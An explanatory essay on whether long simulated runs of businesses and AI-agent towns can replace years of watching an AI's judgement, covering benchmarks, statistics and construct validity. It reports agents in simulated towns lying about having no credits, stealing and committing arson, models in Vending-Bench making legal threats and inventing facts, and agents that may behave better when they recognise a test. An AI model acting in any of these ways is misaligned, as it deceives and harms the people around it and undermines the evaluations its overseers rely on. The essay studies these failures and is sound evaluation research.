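# Long-horizon simulation as a substitute for years of observing an AI's judgement

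## What would it mean to replace years of observation with a simulation?

Long-horizon simulation tests an AI system by having it make decisions over months or years of simulated time in a computer model of a business, a society or some other setting. People normally come to trust someone's judgement by watching that person make many decisions and seeing how they turn out. An AI could go out of use before the results of its decisions are known, so the proposal is to simulate those years instead.

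The agent being tested is an AI model together with its harness, the software that lets it take actions and gives it tools, memory and instructions. The simulator is a program that shows the agent what a person in its position would see, such as sales figures, stock levels and messages. The agent chooses its actions, and the simulator computes the consequences, usually with some random draws, and moves the clock forward. The cycle then repeats. A run is one complete simulation from start to end, and its horizon is its length, measured in decisions or simulated time. A number called the seed fixes the random draws, so a tester can repeat the same sequence of chance events with a different agent.

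### Judgement and the ability to finish a task

Suppose a hospital group hands its purchasing to an agent. If the agent is told to order 10,000 pairs of gloves at the lowest listed price, a clerk can check by the evening whether it did. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) describes most early agent tests in similar terms, with a clear goal, a short period of action and quick feedback. Whether to buy all the gloves from one cheap supplier or pay more to keep a second is a different kind of question, because the agent has to guess how likely the cheap supplier is to fail and make a trade-off between budget and patients that a price list can't settle.

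Judgement is the quality of an agent's choices under uncertainty, conflicting aims and incomplete information, given what the agent could know at the time. The outcome alone therefore doesn't show whether a choice was good. A manager who chose a single supplier on good evidence may have judged well, even if a factory fire later put that supplier out of action. Choosing the supplier without ever looking at its accounts would have been bad judgement even if nothing went wrong.

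Psychologists have studied the abilities behind such choices under the name of wisdom. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) applies this work to AI. It defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot settle. A problem may be intractable because the конflicting values share no common scale, or because nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. It may also lie far outside past experience, or the process behind it may keep changing. The glove contract involves at least a conflict of values, and probably some of these other difficulties.

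Johnson and colleagues argue that people handle these problems at two levels. "Object-level" strategies produce candidate answers through rules of thumb, stories about how a situation will unfold, or formal calculations, but these answers conflict, as proverbs do. "Metacognitive" strategies manage the candidates by seeking missing information, choosing between conflicting answers and checking that the result is plausible. They include intellectual humility (being aware of what one does and does not know), perspective-seeking (drawing on other people's points of view) and context adaptability (spotting what makes a situation like or unlike others). Johnson and colleagues describe a world-class cardiologist who realises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether the patient's unusual situation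 makes the colleague's expertise less useful, and eventually adopts his view.

A test that checked only her final diagnosis would miss nearly all of this, and would score a lucky guess as highly as a carefully reasoned answer. Johnson and colleagues therefore ask that any evaluation of wisdom examine the reasoning as well as the outcome, and that the test situation be as detailed as a real one.

They also hold that present AI systems are weak at metacognition and tend to invent an answer when they should admit ignorance. *Coding wisdom*, a Warwick Business School summary for general readers, describes AI as good at well-defined tasks but weak at messy ones. The article is an opinion piece, and the studies it cites for these failings date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may have improved somewhat. The distinction matters even if they have, because an agent could complete every well-specified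 task it receives without showing the hospital whether to let it choose the suppliers.

### Why watching takes so long

The consequences of a decision take a long time to appear. A second glove supplier, for example, proves useful only when the first one fails, which may be years after the contract is signed. Serious situations are also rare, so a year of satisfactory purchasing consists mostly of ordinary weeks and gives little evidence of how the AI would handle a shortage.

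Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high a failure rate could be despite a clean record. After *n* independent decisions with no serious failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To derive this, let *p* be the chance of a serious failure on any one decision. The chance of making *n* decisions without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time.

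For the hospital, a tolerable rate might be 1 serious failure in 1,000 decisions, or one failure in about 19 years if the AI makes one consequential decision a week. To bound the rate at that level, someone must observe about 3,000 decisions without a failure, which would take some 58 years. A single failure raises the requirement to roughly 4,700 decisions, or 91 years. Developers of self-driving cars have faced the same problem, measured in miles instead of decisions.

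No model will be around for 58 years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one capability index, counted 17 models that took the top of the index between February 2024 and June 2026. They stayed there for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. GPT-4, which led before them, lasted 352 days. If a model made one decision a week for seven weeks and all of them were good, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 35 per cent (using the exact formula, because 3/*n* is inaccurate for so few decisions). The same record over GPT-4's 352 days would lower the bound only to about 6 per cent.

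The seven-week figure needs some care because Epoch AI counted every rise in the index as a change of leader, including rises within the margin of error. It has since changed how it calculates the index, as its *Our latest work* records for November 2026. More importantly, a model that loses the lead doesn't necessarily go out of service, and a hospital could well keep using it for years. The hospital would then be choosing between a model with a short record and a better one with no record. It is hard to say how much of a model's record carries over to its successor, since the successor may differ in exactly the habits that the record covered.

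An AI, unlike a human manager, can also work in many places at once. If copies of one agent each made one decision a week in a hundred hospitals, they would make 3,000 decisions in 30 weeks, so the 58-year figure matters much less for an agent in wide use. But contracts signed in the thirtieth week would still take years to turn out well or badly. The hospitals would also tend to face the same glove shortage in the same month, so their records would provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. And all of them would have to give the job to an agent whose judgement nobody had yet checked.

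### The two assumptions behind a shortcut

Simulating 3,000 decisions takes computing time rather than decades. The rule of three applies to simulated trials as it does to real ones, but only if the trials are independent and the situations represent those the agent will meet in use.

Decisions in a long run are unlikely to be independent, because each one shapes those after it. An agent that signs a bad contract in month two will make its next twenty choices short of money. If 3,000 decisions come from 60 runs of 50 decisions each, and decisions in the same run have a modest correlation of 0.1 (an illustrative figure), the usual correction for clustered samples divides the count by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. That leaves about 510 effective trials, and a rough application of the rule weakens the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 170.

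Unrepresentative situations are a worse problem, because more runs won't reveal them. Suppose one real purchasing decision in 500 happens during a shortage and the agent gets half of those wrong, so its real failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the designers left shortages out of the simulator, the agent can have a perfect record after 3,000 decisions, or even three million. The best argument for simulation is that designers who do think of shortages can stage hundreds of them, and a handful of trials will expose an agent that fails in half. The tester must then weight the results by how often shortages really happen, which has to be measured in the real world.

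### Three forms of the proposal

One form of simulation is a fictional organisation that an agent runs for months or years of simulated time. CEO-Bench has an agent run a software company for 500 simulated days, and the earlier Vending-Bench used a narrower set of business decisions. These simulations are attractive because the agent has to work with the results of its own earlier choices, as a real manager does. CEO-Bench is largely a rule-based simulator, meaning that written equations and rules determine most consequences. Testers can also run the same simulation with a reference policy, which is a fixed strategy such as "reorder when stock falls below two weeks' supply". They can then see whether the agent's deliberation did better than this simple strategy. The drawback is that a long run shows only one course of events, even if it includes hundreds of decisions.

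A simulated society contains other agents that respond to the one being tested. Some may also be under test, and others may be customers, suppliers, citizens or rivals played by a language model. Much of judgement concerns other people's reactions, which equations capture poorly. *CEO Arena* (2026) falls between a simulated organisation and a simulated society, with eight companies run by AI chief executives competing in one market for 500 simulated days. Its testers compare each agent with a reference policy in the same company and under the same seed, while the other agents stay in place and adapt. This lets them measure an agent's effect on its rivals and the market as well as its earnings. They found that private gains can come with losses for the market, a result that a test of one company's profit alone would count as a success.

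The remaining form replaces one long run with many generated scenarios, each calling for one decision or a few. Johnson and colleagues outline a version that starts from the tasks psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. In these tasks, participants face a social dilemma or a choice between options with no common scale and reflect on the next steps, and raters score their reflections on criteria fixed in advance. Researchers would then write new, detailed variants for AIs. Human raters would score the answers, or other models would if their scores converged. Some scenarios would concern the agent's own position, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Because each scenario starts afresh, it is easier to defend treating the results as independent than it is in a 500-day run, but a brief scenario gives the agent no chance to discover in month nine what it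 did wrong in month two. Researchers can recover part of that with counterfactual replay, in which they restart a long simulation from a saved moment with a different decision to see what would have followed.

None of these researchers claims that a simulated record can replace years on the job. Chen and colleagues offer their simulated company as a first step towards measuring a capability. Johnson and colleagues call prior benchmarking crucial, but they also write that "there is no substitute for interacting with the real world" and therefore conclude that AI should enter the world slowly. The stronger claim, that good conduct in a simulation justifies trust in real conduct, needs a separate argument.

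### The inference as a chain

To conclude that the agent would purchase well for the hospitals because it purchased well in the simulator, one has to accept four statements.

1. The agent acts in the simulation as it would outside. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens this link: an agent might take more care in an exam than at work, or take risks because it infers that no patient exists.
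2. The consequences are right. If simulated suppliers forgive late payment and real ones do not, the agent collects good results for a bad habit. The name for any such systematic difference is simulator bias.
3. The situations are representative, in kind and in frequency, or the tester knows how to reweight them.
4. The score measures judgement. A final cash balance also contains outcome luck, the part of a result due to chance events, and it reflects skills of other sorts. An agent in CEO-Bench works by writing code and querying databases, so a poor programmer with sound commercial sense could go bankrupt there.

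The claim that a score measures what the benchmark is named after is easy to overlook, because the name already implies it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the capabilities themselves. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, warns that weak links between tasks and what they are meant to measure lead to poorly supported claims, and calls for better standards. If arithmetic and coding tests have this problem, a test of judgement will have it worse, since experts can disagree about which choice was good.

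A tester can also check the whole chain at once by measuring how well simulated results predict real ones, which is called predictive validity. This requires some real results for comparison.

Running more simulations reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce errors in the links. Let *b* be the amount by which the agent's real failure rate exceeds its simulated one, whether because the agent behaves differently outside the simulator or because the simulated consequences or situations were wrong. The rule of three bounds only the simulated rate, so after *n* independent simulated decisions without a failure, the bound on the real rate is 3/*n* + *b*. If nobody can rule out a *b* of 1 in 100, then 3,000 such decisions support a bound of 1.1 per cent, and three million support a bound of about 1 per cent. To estimate *b*, the tester needs observations from outside the simulator.

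## How do business and management simulations compress years into one run?

Business simulations save time by skipping the waiting between decisions, so a run lasts about as long as the model takes to think. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had agents manage a football club for 20 simulated years. When a simple script makes the decisions, all 20 years run in 76 seconds on one processor core. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had agents run a start-up for a simulated year, which took Claude Opus 4.6 about 70 minutes.

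CEO-Bench is worth examining closely because Chen and colleagues published its equations. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds after 500 days. If cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. Each simulated week, the agent can make unlimited use of 34 tools, which cover prices, advertising, product development, server capacity, customer support and sales to large companies. It can also search a 19-table database of records such as orders, subscriptions and support requests. It then uses a further command to move the clock forward a week.

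The market has 26 customer groups, and the agent discovers some of them only by paying for market research. Each customer has a private budget and private quality standards, which the agent has to infer from what customers do.

### From a price rise to the cash balance

Suppose 1,000 customers pay $25 a month for NovaMind's middle plan, and the agent raises the price to $30. The company bills each customer every 30 days, so only about 230 are due to be billed at the new price in the first week. The customer numbers are illustrative, but the mechanisms come from CEO-Bench.

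On a customer's billing day, the simulator works out the lowest quality that the customer will accept at that price:

Q_req(C) = q_min + (q_max − q_min) × ψ(C/c)

Here *C* is the price, *c* is the most the customer would ever pay, and q_min and q_max are the customer's lowest and highest quality demands. The function ψ rises with the price, so customers demand the most quality when the price is near the limit of their budget. The simulator compares this requirement with the quality the customer perceives, which depends on the product, outages, unanswered support requests, usage limits and in-app advertising. The customer chooses the plan that exceeds the requirement by the most, and cancels if no plan meets it.

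If 100 customers cancel in the first month and nobody changes plan, revenue still rises from $25,000 to $27,000. It would fall below $25,000 only if more than 166 left. An agent that looked only at the first month would call the price rise a success.

Other effects take longer. The 900 remaining customers are less satisfied, because satisfaction is the gap between perceived and required quality. The simulator updates it gradually:

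S_t = λS_(t−1) + (1 − λ)G_t

where G_t is today's gap and λ sets how slowly opinions change. If λ were 0.9, about half of the change would come through in a week. Less satisfied customers send in more support requests, and unanswered requests lower the quality they will weigh against the price next month. The company's reputation suffers too, with an extra drop for every cancellation. Since the expected number of new prospects is proportional to reputation, a 10 per cent fall in reputation means 10 per cent fewer prospects from the same advertising.

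Months later, a competitor may improve its product, which raises the quality customers expect. Those who were barely satisfied at $30 then leave, though they might have stayed at $25. The agent can see these cancellations but not the satisfaction scores or the competitor's timetable. An economic downturn may also be cutting sales in the same weeks. The price rise may still have been right, since it brought in cash early and fewer users cost less to serve. To find out, the agent has to estimate what would have happened at the old price.

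Investment costs money before it brings any gain. The company pays for a research project at the start, and the project improves quality by a random amount after a random delay. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash had fallen by more than a third, to about $626,000, by day 30 and later grew to $12.6 million. Anyone who judged the agent after a month would have seen the loss but not the growth.

### Why a fixed rule beat every model

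Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and ranked them by their best run. Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. The other 13 models finished every run with less than the $1 million they started with, and four of them went bankrupt all three times. Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but it lost 96 per cent of its starting money even in its best run. Ranking by best run makes an erratic model look better than it is, since GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt at around day 190 in its other two runs.

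All of them did worse than a reference policy that used no language model and finished with $15.8 million. The policy charges fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55 for three plans and sells to a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to it. It adjusts server capacity to recent use and stops most optional spending if cash drops to $100,000. It does no market research and never negotiates with large customers.

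Chen and colleagues chose the short list of rules by grid search, which means trying every combination of a few options. The options were two price lists, two targeting rules, three levels of spending and two cash floors, or 24 combinations in all. They ran each combination through the full 500 days with seed 42, the same seed that the agents faced. The winner was therefore the combination that best suited this particular sequence of competitor launches and demand surges, whereas the agents met the same market unprepared, so the rules' better result doesn't by itself show that the models have worse judgement.

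The rule also had information that the agents lacked. Each customer group responds best to a certain advertising channel. An agent has to work out which one from its sales records, while the rule looks it up in the simulator's own table. The list of options probably also drew partly on inside knowledge, because the people who wrote the simulator wrote the list.

The rule's $15.8 million shows that steady, simple management could make good money in this market, so the models did not fail because the task was impossible. To find out whether such a rule would beat them in an unfamiliar market, testers would have to choose it on some seeds and then compare it with the agents on new ones, without the channel table. Chen and colleagues give a final balance only for the winning settings, so it is unclear whether an average combination would have beaten Claude Fable 5 even on seed 42. They also estimate,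 very roughly, that about $2.2 billion was attainable. If that is anywhere near right, the rule earned less than 1 per cent of what was possible and is a poor guide to excellent management.

CEO-Bench's rule combines simple management with privileged information, so its lead over the models could come from either. Wang and colleagues separated the two in FM-Bench by using two scripts. One follows sensible rules for wages, transfers and team selection without any hidden information, and scored 17 on average. The other can read every player's true ability and every seller's lowest acceptable price, and scored 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91 without access to the hidden information.

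### Simulated time and the number of decisions

The best-known ancestor of these tests is Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025. An agent ran one simulated vending machine, and He and colleagues report that models fell into repetitive loops, invented facts and made legal threats. Its successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, finds suppliers on the internet and bargains with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

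In YC-Bench the agent starts with $200,000 and assigns eight employees to contracts from six clients. About a third of clients are dishonest, and their contracts grow to at least three times the advertised work once the agent accepts them. The agent can identify these clients only from its own failures. Five of the 12 models made a profit on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best with $1.27 million.

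*EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents three smaller simulations built on a common design. In one, the agent runs a vending business, in another it works as a freelancer who can burn out, and in the third it manages an online content platform.

| Simulator | Simulated time | Decisions in one run | Score | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues | 500 days | About 72 weekly rounds, with unlimited actions in each | Final cash | 3, all on one seed |
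| Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs | 1 year | 3,000–6,000 messages | Final bank balance | 5 |
| YC-Bench, He and colleagues | 1 year | Hundreds of turns | Final company funds | 3, on three seeds |
| FM-Bench, Wang and colleagues | 20 years | 340–400 stops, with unlimited actions in each | Honours, growth in net worth and squad value | 3, on three seeds |
| EcoGym, Hu and colleagues | 365 days in each of three simulations | At most 1,460 (vending), 1,825 (freelance) or 365 (platform) actions | Net worth, income or average daily users | 5 (vending) or 3 (the others) |

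The units in the third column don't match, since an AI may use one message only to check the stock but may change every price in one weekly round. Even so, the simulation that covers the most years doesn't have the most decisions. FM-Bench has 340 to 400 stops, or 17 to 20 a year. A club plays 30 league matches a year, so at least ten of them pass without a new decision about the team. A real manager would spend those weeks watching training, talking to players and changing plans.

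The length of simulated time determines which delayed consequences can appear. A youth academy that takes six years to produce good players looks like a waste of money in a three-year run. A run with more decisions also shows a tester more of the agent's conduct, but decisions within one run are correlated, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. After the correction for clustered samples, with the same illustrative correlation of 0.1, a run of 370 decisions counts as only about ten independent ones, and no run of any length can count as more than ten. Decisions many years apart are probably less closely related than that, so the true limit may be higher. Even so, testers who want more evidence will generally learn more from doing another run than from extending one by a simulated decade.

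Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the extra years matter. On one seed, the models' ranking after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking, which rose to 0.78 after 15 years. DeepSeek V4 Pro led at years five and ten but finished twelfth, so a five-year test would have chosen a different winner. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring, which uses net worth from the last three seasons. The models were also closer together at year five, when small accidents could easily change their order.

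Long delays between decisions and results make a simulation harder to learn from, for people as well as models. Six people played FM-Bench for the first time, and their most frequent complaint was that they couldn't tell which decision had caused a losing season. Four of them permanently lost their jobs in the game before the 20 simulated years ended. The most successful player tied with the model ranked thirteenth of 15, after ten hours of play.

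### How an agent keeps track of its own past

Agents in these simulations often can't remember why they raised prices three months earlier, whereas a human manager usually can. At the start of each simulated week, CEO-Bench's harness deletes the record of the agent's actions and keeps only the agent's instructions and a memory file the agent writes. The company database includes past settings, so the agent can look up when a price changed, but it will know why only if it made a note. FM-Bench starts a new conversation at every stop and passes on the agent's notebook with a summary of the club's situation. YC-Bench keeps the last 20 turns along with the agent's notes, and EcoGym keeps the last 128 steps.

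Wang and colleagues point out that 20 years of football produce far more text than a model can take in at once, so some of it has to be left out. If the harness decided what to keep, the score would partly measure the harness. These tests therefore leave the choice to the agent, which treats all models alike but means that every test also measures how well the agent takes notes.

A model's notes seem to matter a good deal. He et al. found that note use was the strongest predictor of success in YC-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and had usually blacklisted the dishonest clients by the 25th turn. In two-thirds of all runs, the model never named a client to avoid in its notes. This is only a correlation across 12 models, and better models may simply be better at both taking notes and running the company. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a counterexample from FM-Bench. It came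 last even though it kept about as much of its notebook from season to season as most models did.

A model can write down a good rule and then fail to follow it. In one YC-Bench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take on one contract at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. In an FM-Bench league where all 15 models managed rival clubs, Claude Opus 4.8 noted in year ten that idle cash should go into better players, but it finished the 20 years with about 2.1 billion credits unspent.

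A poor result may mean that the agent misread the situation, failed to record what it had learned, or ignored its own advice. A tester can't tell which from the final balance and has to compare the agent's notes with its log of actions. If the hospital group's purchasing agent would have access to every past contract and e-mail, a simulation that wipes its memory each week could underrate it, and one with a better memory system than the hospital's could overrate it.

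### What a final balance captures and what it misses

A final balance reflects several parts of judgement at once, because an agent has to invest before the results are visible, keep enough money for bad months and change a plan that has stopped working. Chen and colleagues asked agents each week to forecast their cash four weeks ahead, and early in the run Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much more accurate forecasts than three weaker models. In FM-Bench, higher-scoring models tended to cut slow-paying investments towards the end (a rank correlation of −0.58 with the score), leave less cash idle (−0.50) and renew contracts earlier (+0.45). Only the first of these correlations passes the usual 5 per cent significance test, which with 15 models requires a size above about 0.52, but all three had the same sign on every seed.

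A high score in one simulated business is weak evidence of good judgement in general, because models' rankings vary widely between simulations. Eleven models appear both in CEO-Bench and in FM-Bench's single-model test, and the correlation between their rankings in the two is only about 0.18. Kimi K2.6, which lost nearly all its money in CEO-Bench, came second in FM-Bench. Claude Opus 4.8 came third in CEO-Bench and twelfth in FM-Bench. Some of the disagreement must be chance, as each model had only three runs in each test and Chen and colleagues ranked models by their best run. But the simulations also require different skills, such as programming in CEO-Bench and haggling over transfers in FM-Bench. Rankings also vary between tasks within EcoGym, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of nine models at running the content platform and the worst at freelancing.

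The balance also reflects harm to other people only if it eventually costs the company money. CEO-Bench lets an agent give discounts to individual customers, so the agent could charge loyal customers more than new ones for the same service. In the published equations, customers compare the price with the quality they receive, not with what others pay, so unfair pricing costs the company money only if a customer finds their own price too high.

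Restraint has the same problem. EcoGym scores its content platform by average daily users. Hu and colleagues report that the leading model filled the platform with 643 items of middling quality, while the runner-up produced 326 better ones. They credit the leader with recognising that quantity mattered more, which was true under that scoring rule. The score can't show whether a good manager would want about twice as many items at lower quality. A hospital's purchasing agent could similarly improve its year-end figures by buying cheaper gloves that tear more often, if torn gloves never show up in the accounts. A score that stops on a fixed day also doesn't count what the agent leaves behind, which may be why two of the three profitable models in CEO-Bench had no customers left at the end of their best runs.

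Adding more goals to the score helps only partly. FM-Bench combines honours, growth in net worth and the value of the squad:

18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 sign(V) ln(1 + |V|/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

where *H* is honours points, *V* is the growth in net worth and *M* is the squad's value. Winning the league brings 100 honours points. The first 100 add 17.7 to the score, but going from 1,000 to 1,100 adds only 1.6. This is a sensible way to stop one goal from dominating. However, how much a trophy is worth in money is just the kind of conflict between values that calls for judgement, and Wang and colleagues settled it themselves when they chose the weights. An agent can show that it pursues their compromise well, but not that it could have found a reasonable one.

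These simulations barely test whether an agent knows when to ask for help. An agent in CEO-Bench can pay for market research, which rewards it for noticing that it lacks information, but it has no owner to consult about a risky plan and no colleague who knows a customer better. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent is told explicitly that its employer will give no further help and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". An agent therefore can't show that it would sensibly check with its employer before signing a large contract, and it loses nothing if it never would. Testers could add an owner who answers questions after a few simulated days, then see whether the agent asks about the decisions that justify the wait and makes the rest on its own.

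## What do simulated societies show, and do their members behave like people?

Real customers, suppliers and rival buyers talk to each other, but the customers in the simulated companies described so far do not. If a hospital's purchasing agent sees other hospitals doubling their glove orders and doubles its own, it may be protecting its patients or helping to cause the shortage it fears. Testers need more than one buyer to study this, and a simulated society provides them.

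### How a simulated society runs

Many current platforms build on *Generative Agents*, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2023. They created Smallville, a village of 25 characters, and had a language model play all of them. Each character started with a short description of its job, habits and relationships. The software then recorded, in plain sentences, what the character saw and did. This record soon grew too long for the model to read at every step, so the software scored each memory for recency, importance and relevance to the present moment, and showed the model only the highest-scoring ones. From time to time the model also drew general conclusions from recent memories and stored those too.

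Characters influenced each other because one character's words became another's memories. The researchers gave a café owner called Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and left the rest to the characters. News of the party spread through the village by conversation, and five of the 12 invited characters came.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate town, with over 40 locations and more than 120 tools. At the start of each turn, the software gives an agent a new prompt containing the time, the weather, the other residents' locations, and the agent's own role, relationships and memories. The agent then uses tools, one at a time, until it ends its turn. Some tools work only in certain places, so an agent has to walk to the town hall to vote. The prompt also reports the agent's four needs. Energy matters most, because an agent dies when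 its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can get more by winning a grant in a vote of its peers, asking for them or stealing them.

The log of one run shows how a single act spreads. At 19:33 on the first day, an agent called Flora threatened another called Anchor over unpaid "taxes". Five minutes later Flora stole Anchor's credits, which left Anchor with less to spend on energy. Anchor threatened Flora with a town-wide bounty within the same minute. Both agents would have the quarrel in memory, and the software would show it to them again when it seemed relevant. By the end of the day five agents had broken the rules, in chains of punches, threats and thefts.

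### The case for testing in a society first

Some researchers want developers to test AI in such worlds before releasing it. Jacob Cannell made an early and ambitious version of this argument in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong. Engineers usually make a technology safe by testing prototypes and fixing what fails, but a very powerful AI's failure in the real world might be impossible to fix. Cannell therefore proposed a "simbox", a sealed simulated world where researchers could watch whole populations of agents and see which designs reliably cared about others. The agents would grow up inside it and know nothing of computers, so they would have no reason to suspect a test and behave better because of it.

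Raising an agent in a world without computers would solve the problem of evaluation awareness, but the agent's good conduct would be little evidence of how the model a hospital would buy behaves. That model would have been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including writing about AI tests.

Akkil and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. Their agents receive real news and New York weather, have access to the internet, and know from their prompts that they are AI agents in a place called Emergence World. The researchers built it because AI agents will increasingly work alongside other developers' agents, which their own operators can't control. Testing each model alone can't reveal how models will interact, so the researchers suggest that safety certification should test representative mixtures of models under the conditions in which they will operate.

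### Five towns, fifteen days

Akkil and colleagues tried this with five towns of ten agents each, all with the same rules, roles and starting resources. In four towns every agent ran on the same model, a different one in each town, and the fifth town mixed all four models. To save money, they used the developers' cheaper "fast", "flash" or "mini" versions for three of the four. All four models have since had successors.

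The table combines their results with the crime totals in *Emergence World*, a web page by Emergence AI, the New York start-up that built the platform. A crime here means a successful punch, theft or arson.

| Residents' model | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
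| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, close to 55% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | Few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | No votes |

A town's crime rate did not determine whether its residents survived. The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day, but the Grok town collapsed while every Gemini resident lived. The GPT-5-mini residents committed almost no crimes and all died. Residents could die only by running out of energy or being voted out by the others, so survival depended heavily on remembering to earn credits and recharge. That is a useful skill, but it is closer to finishing a task than to judgement.

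The crime totals are also hard to interpret, because the instructions partly invited crime. Every agent's prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to regain influence, but also classed physical violence as a crime. The "conflict mediator" had to create disagreement, if necessary through "physical confrontations", and the "intel specialist" had instructions to "take what you can". An agent that threw a punch may have been following its assigned role. The prompts alone can't explain why the towns differed so much, since every town had the same ones. But the towns may have differed because each model resolved the contradiction between its role and the law in its own way, and few employers would write such a contradiction into a job description.

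The voting rule probably exaggerates how much the Claude town's residents agreed. Emergence AI describes the town's 98 per cent approval as a "rubber-stamp" dynamic, but a proposal passed automatically once seven of the ten residents, including the proposer, supported it. The town cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, close to the six that a proposer needed from others. If voting closed once a proposal passed, the figures left out any opponents who had not yet voted.

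### What the clean record left out

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. Agents there told their neighbours that they had no credits and would soon shut down, although the town's ledger showed credits in their accounts. Akkil and colleagues had another language model search the logs for deception, then checked its findings against the ledger. They confirmed 18 false claims of poverty in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. The language model counted a claim sent to five neighbours as five lies, and its 29 flags in the Claude town came from only about six episodes. Eleven of those flags were for experiments that agents had openly declared.

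Checking the classifier's flags showed that it would have been badly misleading on its own. Only 12 of the 28 deceptions it flagged in the mixed town were confirmed, and some of the others were truthful reports of theft and arson that someone else had committed. Most talk of corruption also led to no action. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but only two such deals went through across all five towns.

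The timing of the lies matters more for anyone who wants to replace years of observation. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town until the tenth day, so a tester who stopped after a week would have reported no lies. This is hard to reconcile with another finding by Akkil and colleagues, that the towns' paths separated in the first week and that early signs might therefore predict the outcome. Early signs may predict gross outcomes such as collapse, but they did not predict honesty in the town that looked safest. Early rankings in FM-Bench were also a poor guide to the final ones.

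Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* relays the researchers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This doesn't fit the Grok log well, since fighting broke out within hours, though time does seem to have mattered for the Claude agents' lies.

### One reported run, and no time saved

Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times", without giving the number, and report one representative run of each. They write that the exact figures varied between runs but the general character of each town stayed the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody else can check it without the other runs. A town's ten residents don't count as ten independent trials, because one theft can set off a week of reprisals. Akkil and colleagues accept the limitation and make no statistical claims about which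 model is better.

The published figures also disagree in places. The web page gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. One part of the paper attributes 28 arsons in that town to Flora, and another gives 56. The broad contrast between the towns holds despite such errors, but small differences are weak evidence.

The towns in Emergence World ran in real time on New York's clock, so 15 days in a town took 15 real days. Agents can be observed there without their arson doing real damage, but simulating a year would take a year.

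The Claude town could probably run faster. One agent, Kade, took 1,826 actions, or about 120 a day. If all ten residents were as active, acted strictly in turn and took ten seconds per action, a day's activity would fit into less than three and a half hours. Testers would have to replace the live news with recorded news, and the platform already lets them switch off outside feeds. Project Sid, a 2024 experiment with agents in Minecraft, got through 12 game days in four hours. At that speed, a simulated year would take about five days.

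### Is it the model or the whole system that has to be safe?

Akkil and colleagues conclude mainly from the mixed town that testers should judge the safety of the deployed system, meaning the agents, their environment and how they affect each other. Their reason is that a model's behaviour depends on the other agents around it. They also cite a 2024 mathematical result by Wolf and colleagues, which shows that if a model has any chance of producing some behaviour, a prompt of limited length can elicit it. Training can make this harder but can't guarantee safety, and a long-running agent keeps reading text that its developers never anticipated.

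Much of the attention went to the Claude agents, which broke no rules among themselves but committed three violations in the mixed town. Kade committed all three. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, and Kade responded by threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice. This looks like retaliation against one offender, and Kade did not go on to rob anyone else. These details support a narrower reading than Emergence AI's suggestion that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

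The numbers are too small to show that Kade's character changed anyway. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town, with a violation rate of about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, its 1,826 actions in the Claude town would include 1.3 violations on average, and none about a quarter of the time. Its clean record there could therefore be chance. Nobody in the Claude town burned down its house, which could also explain the difference.

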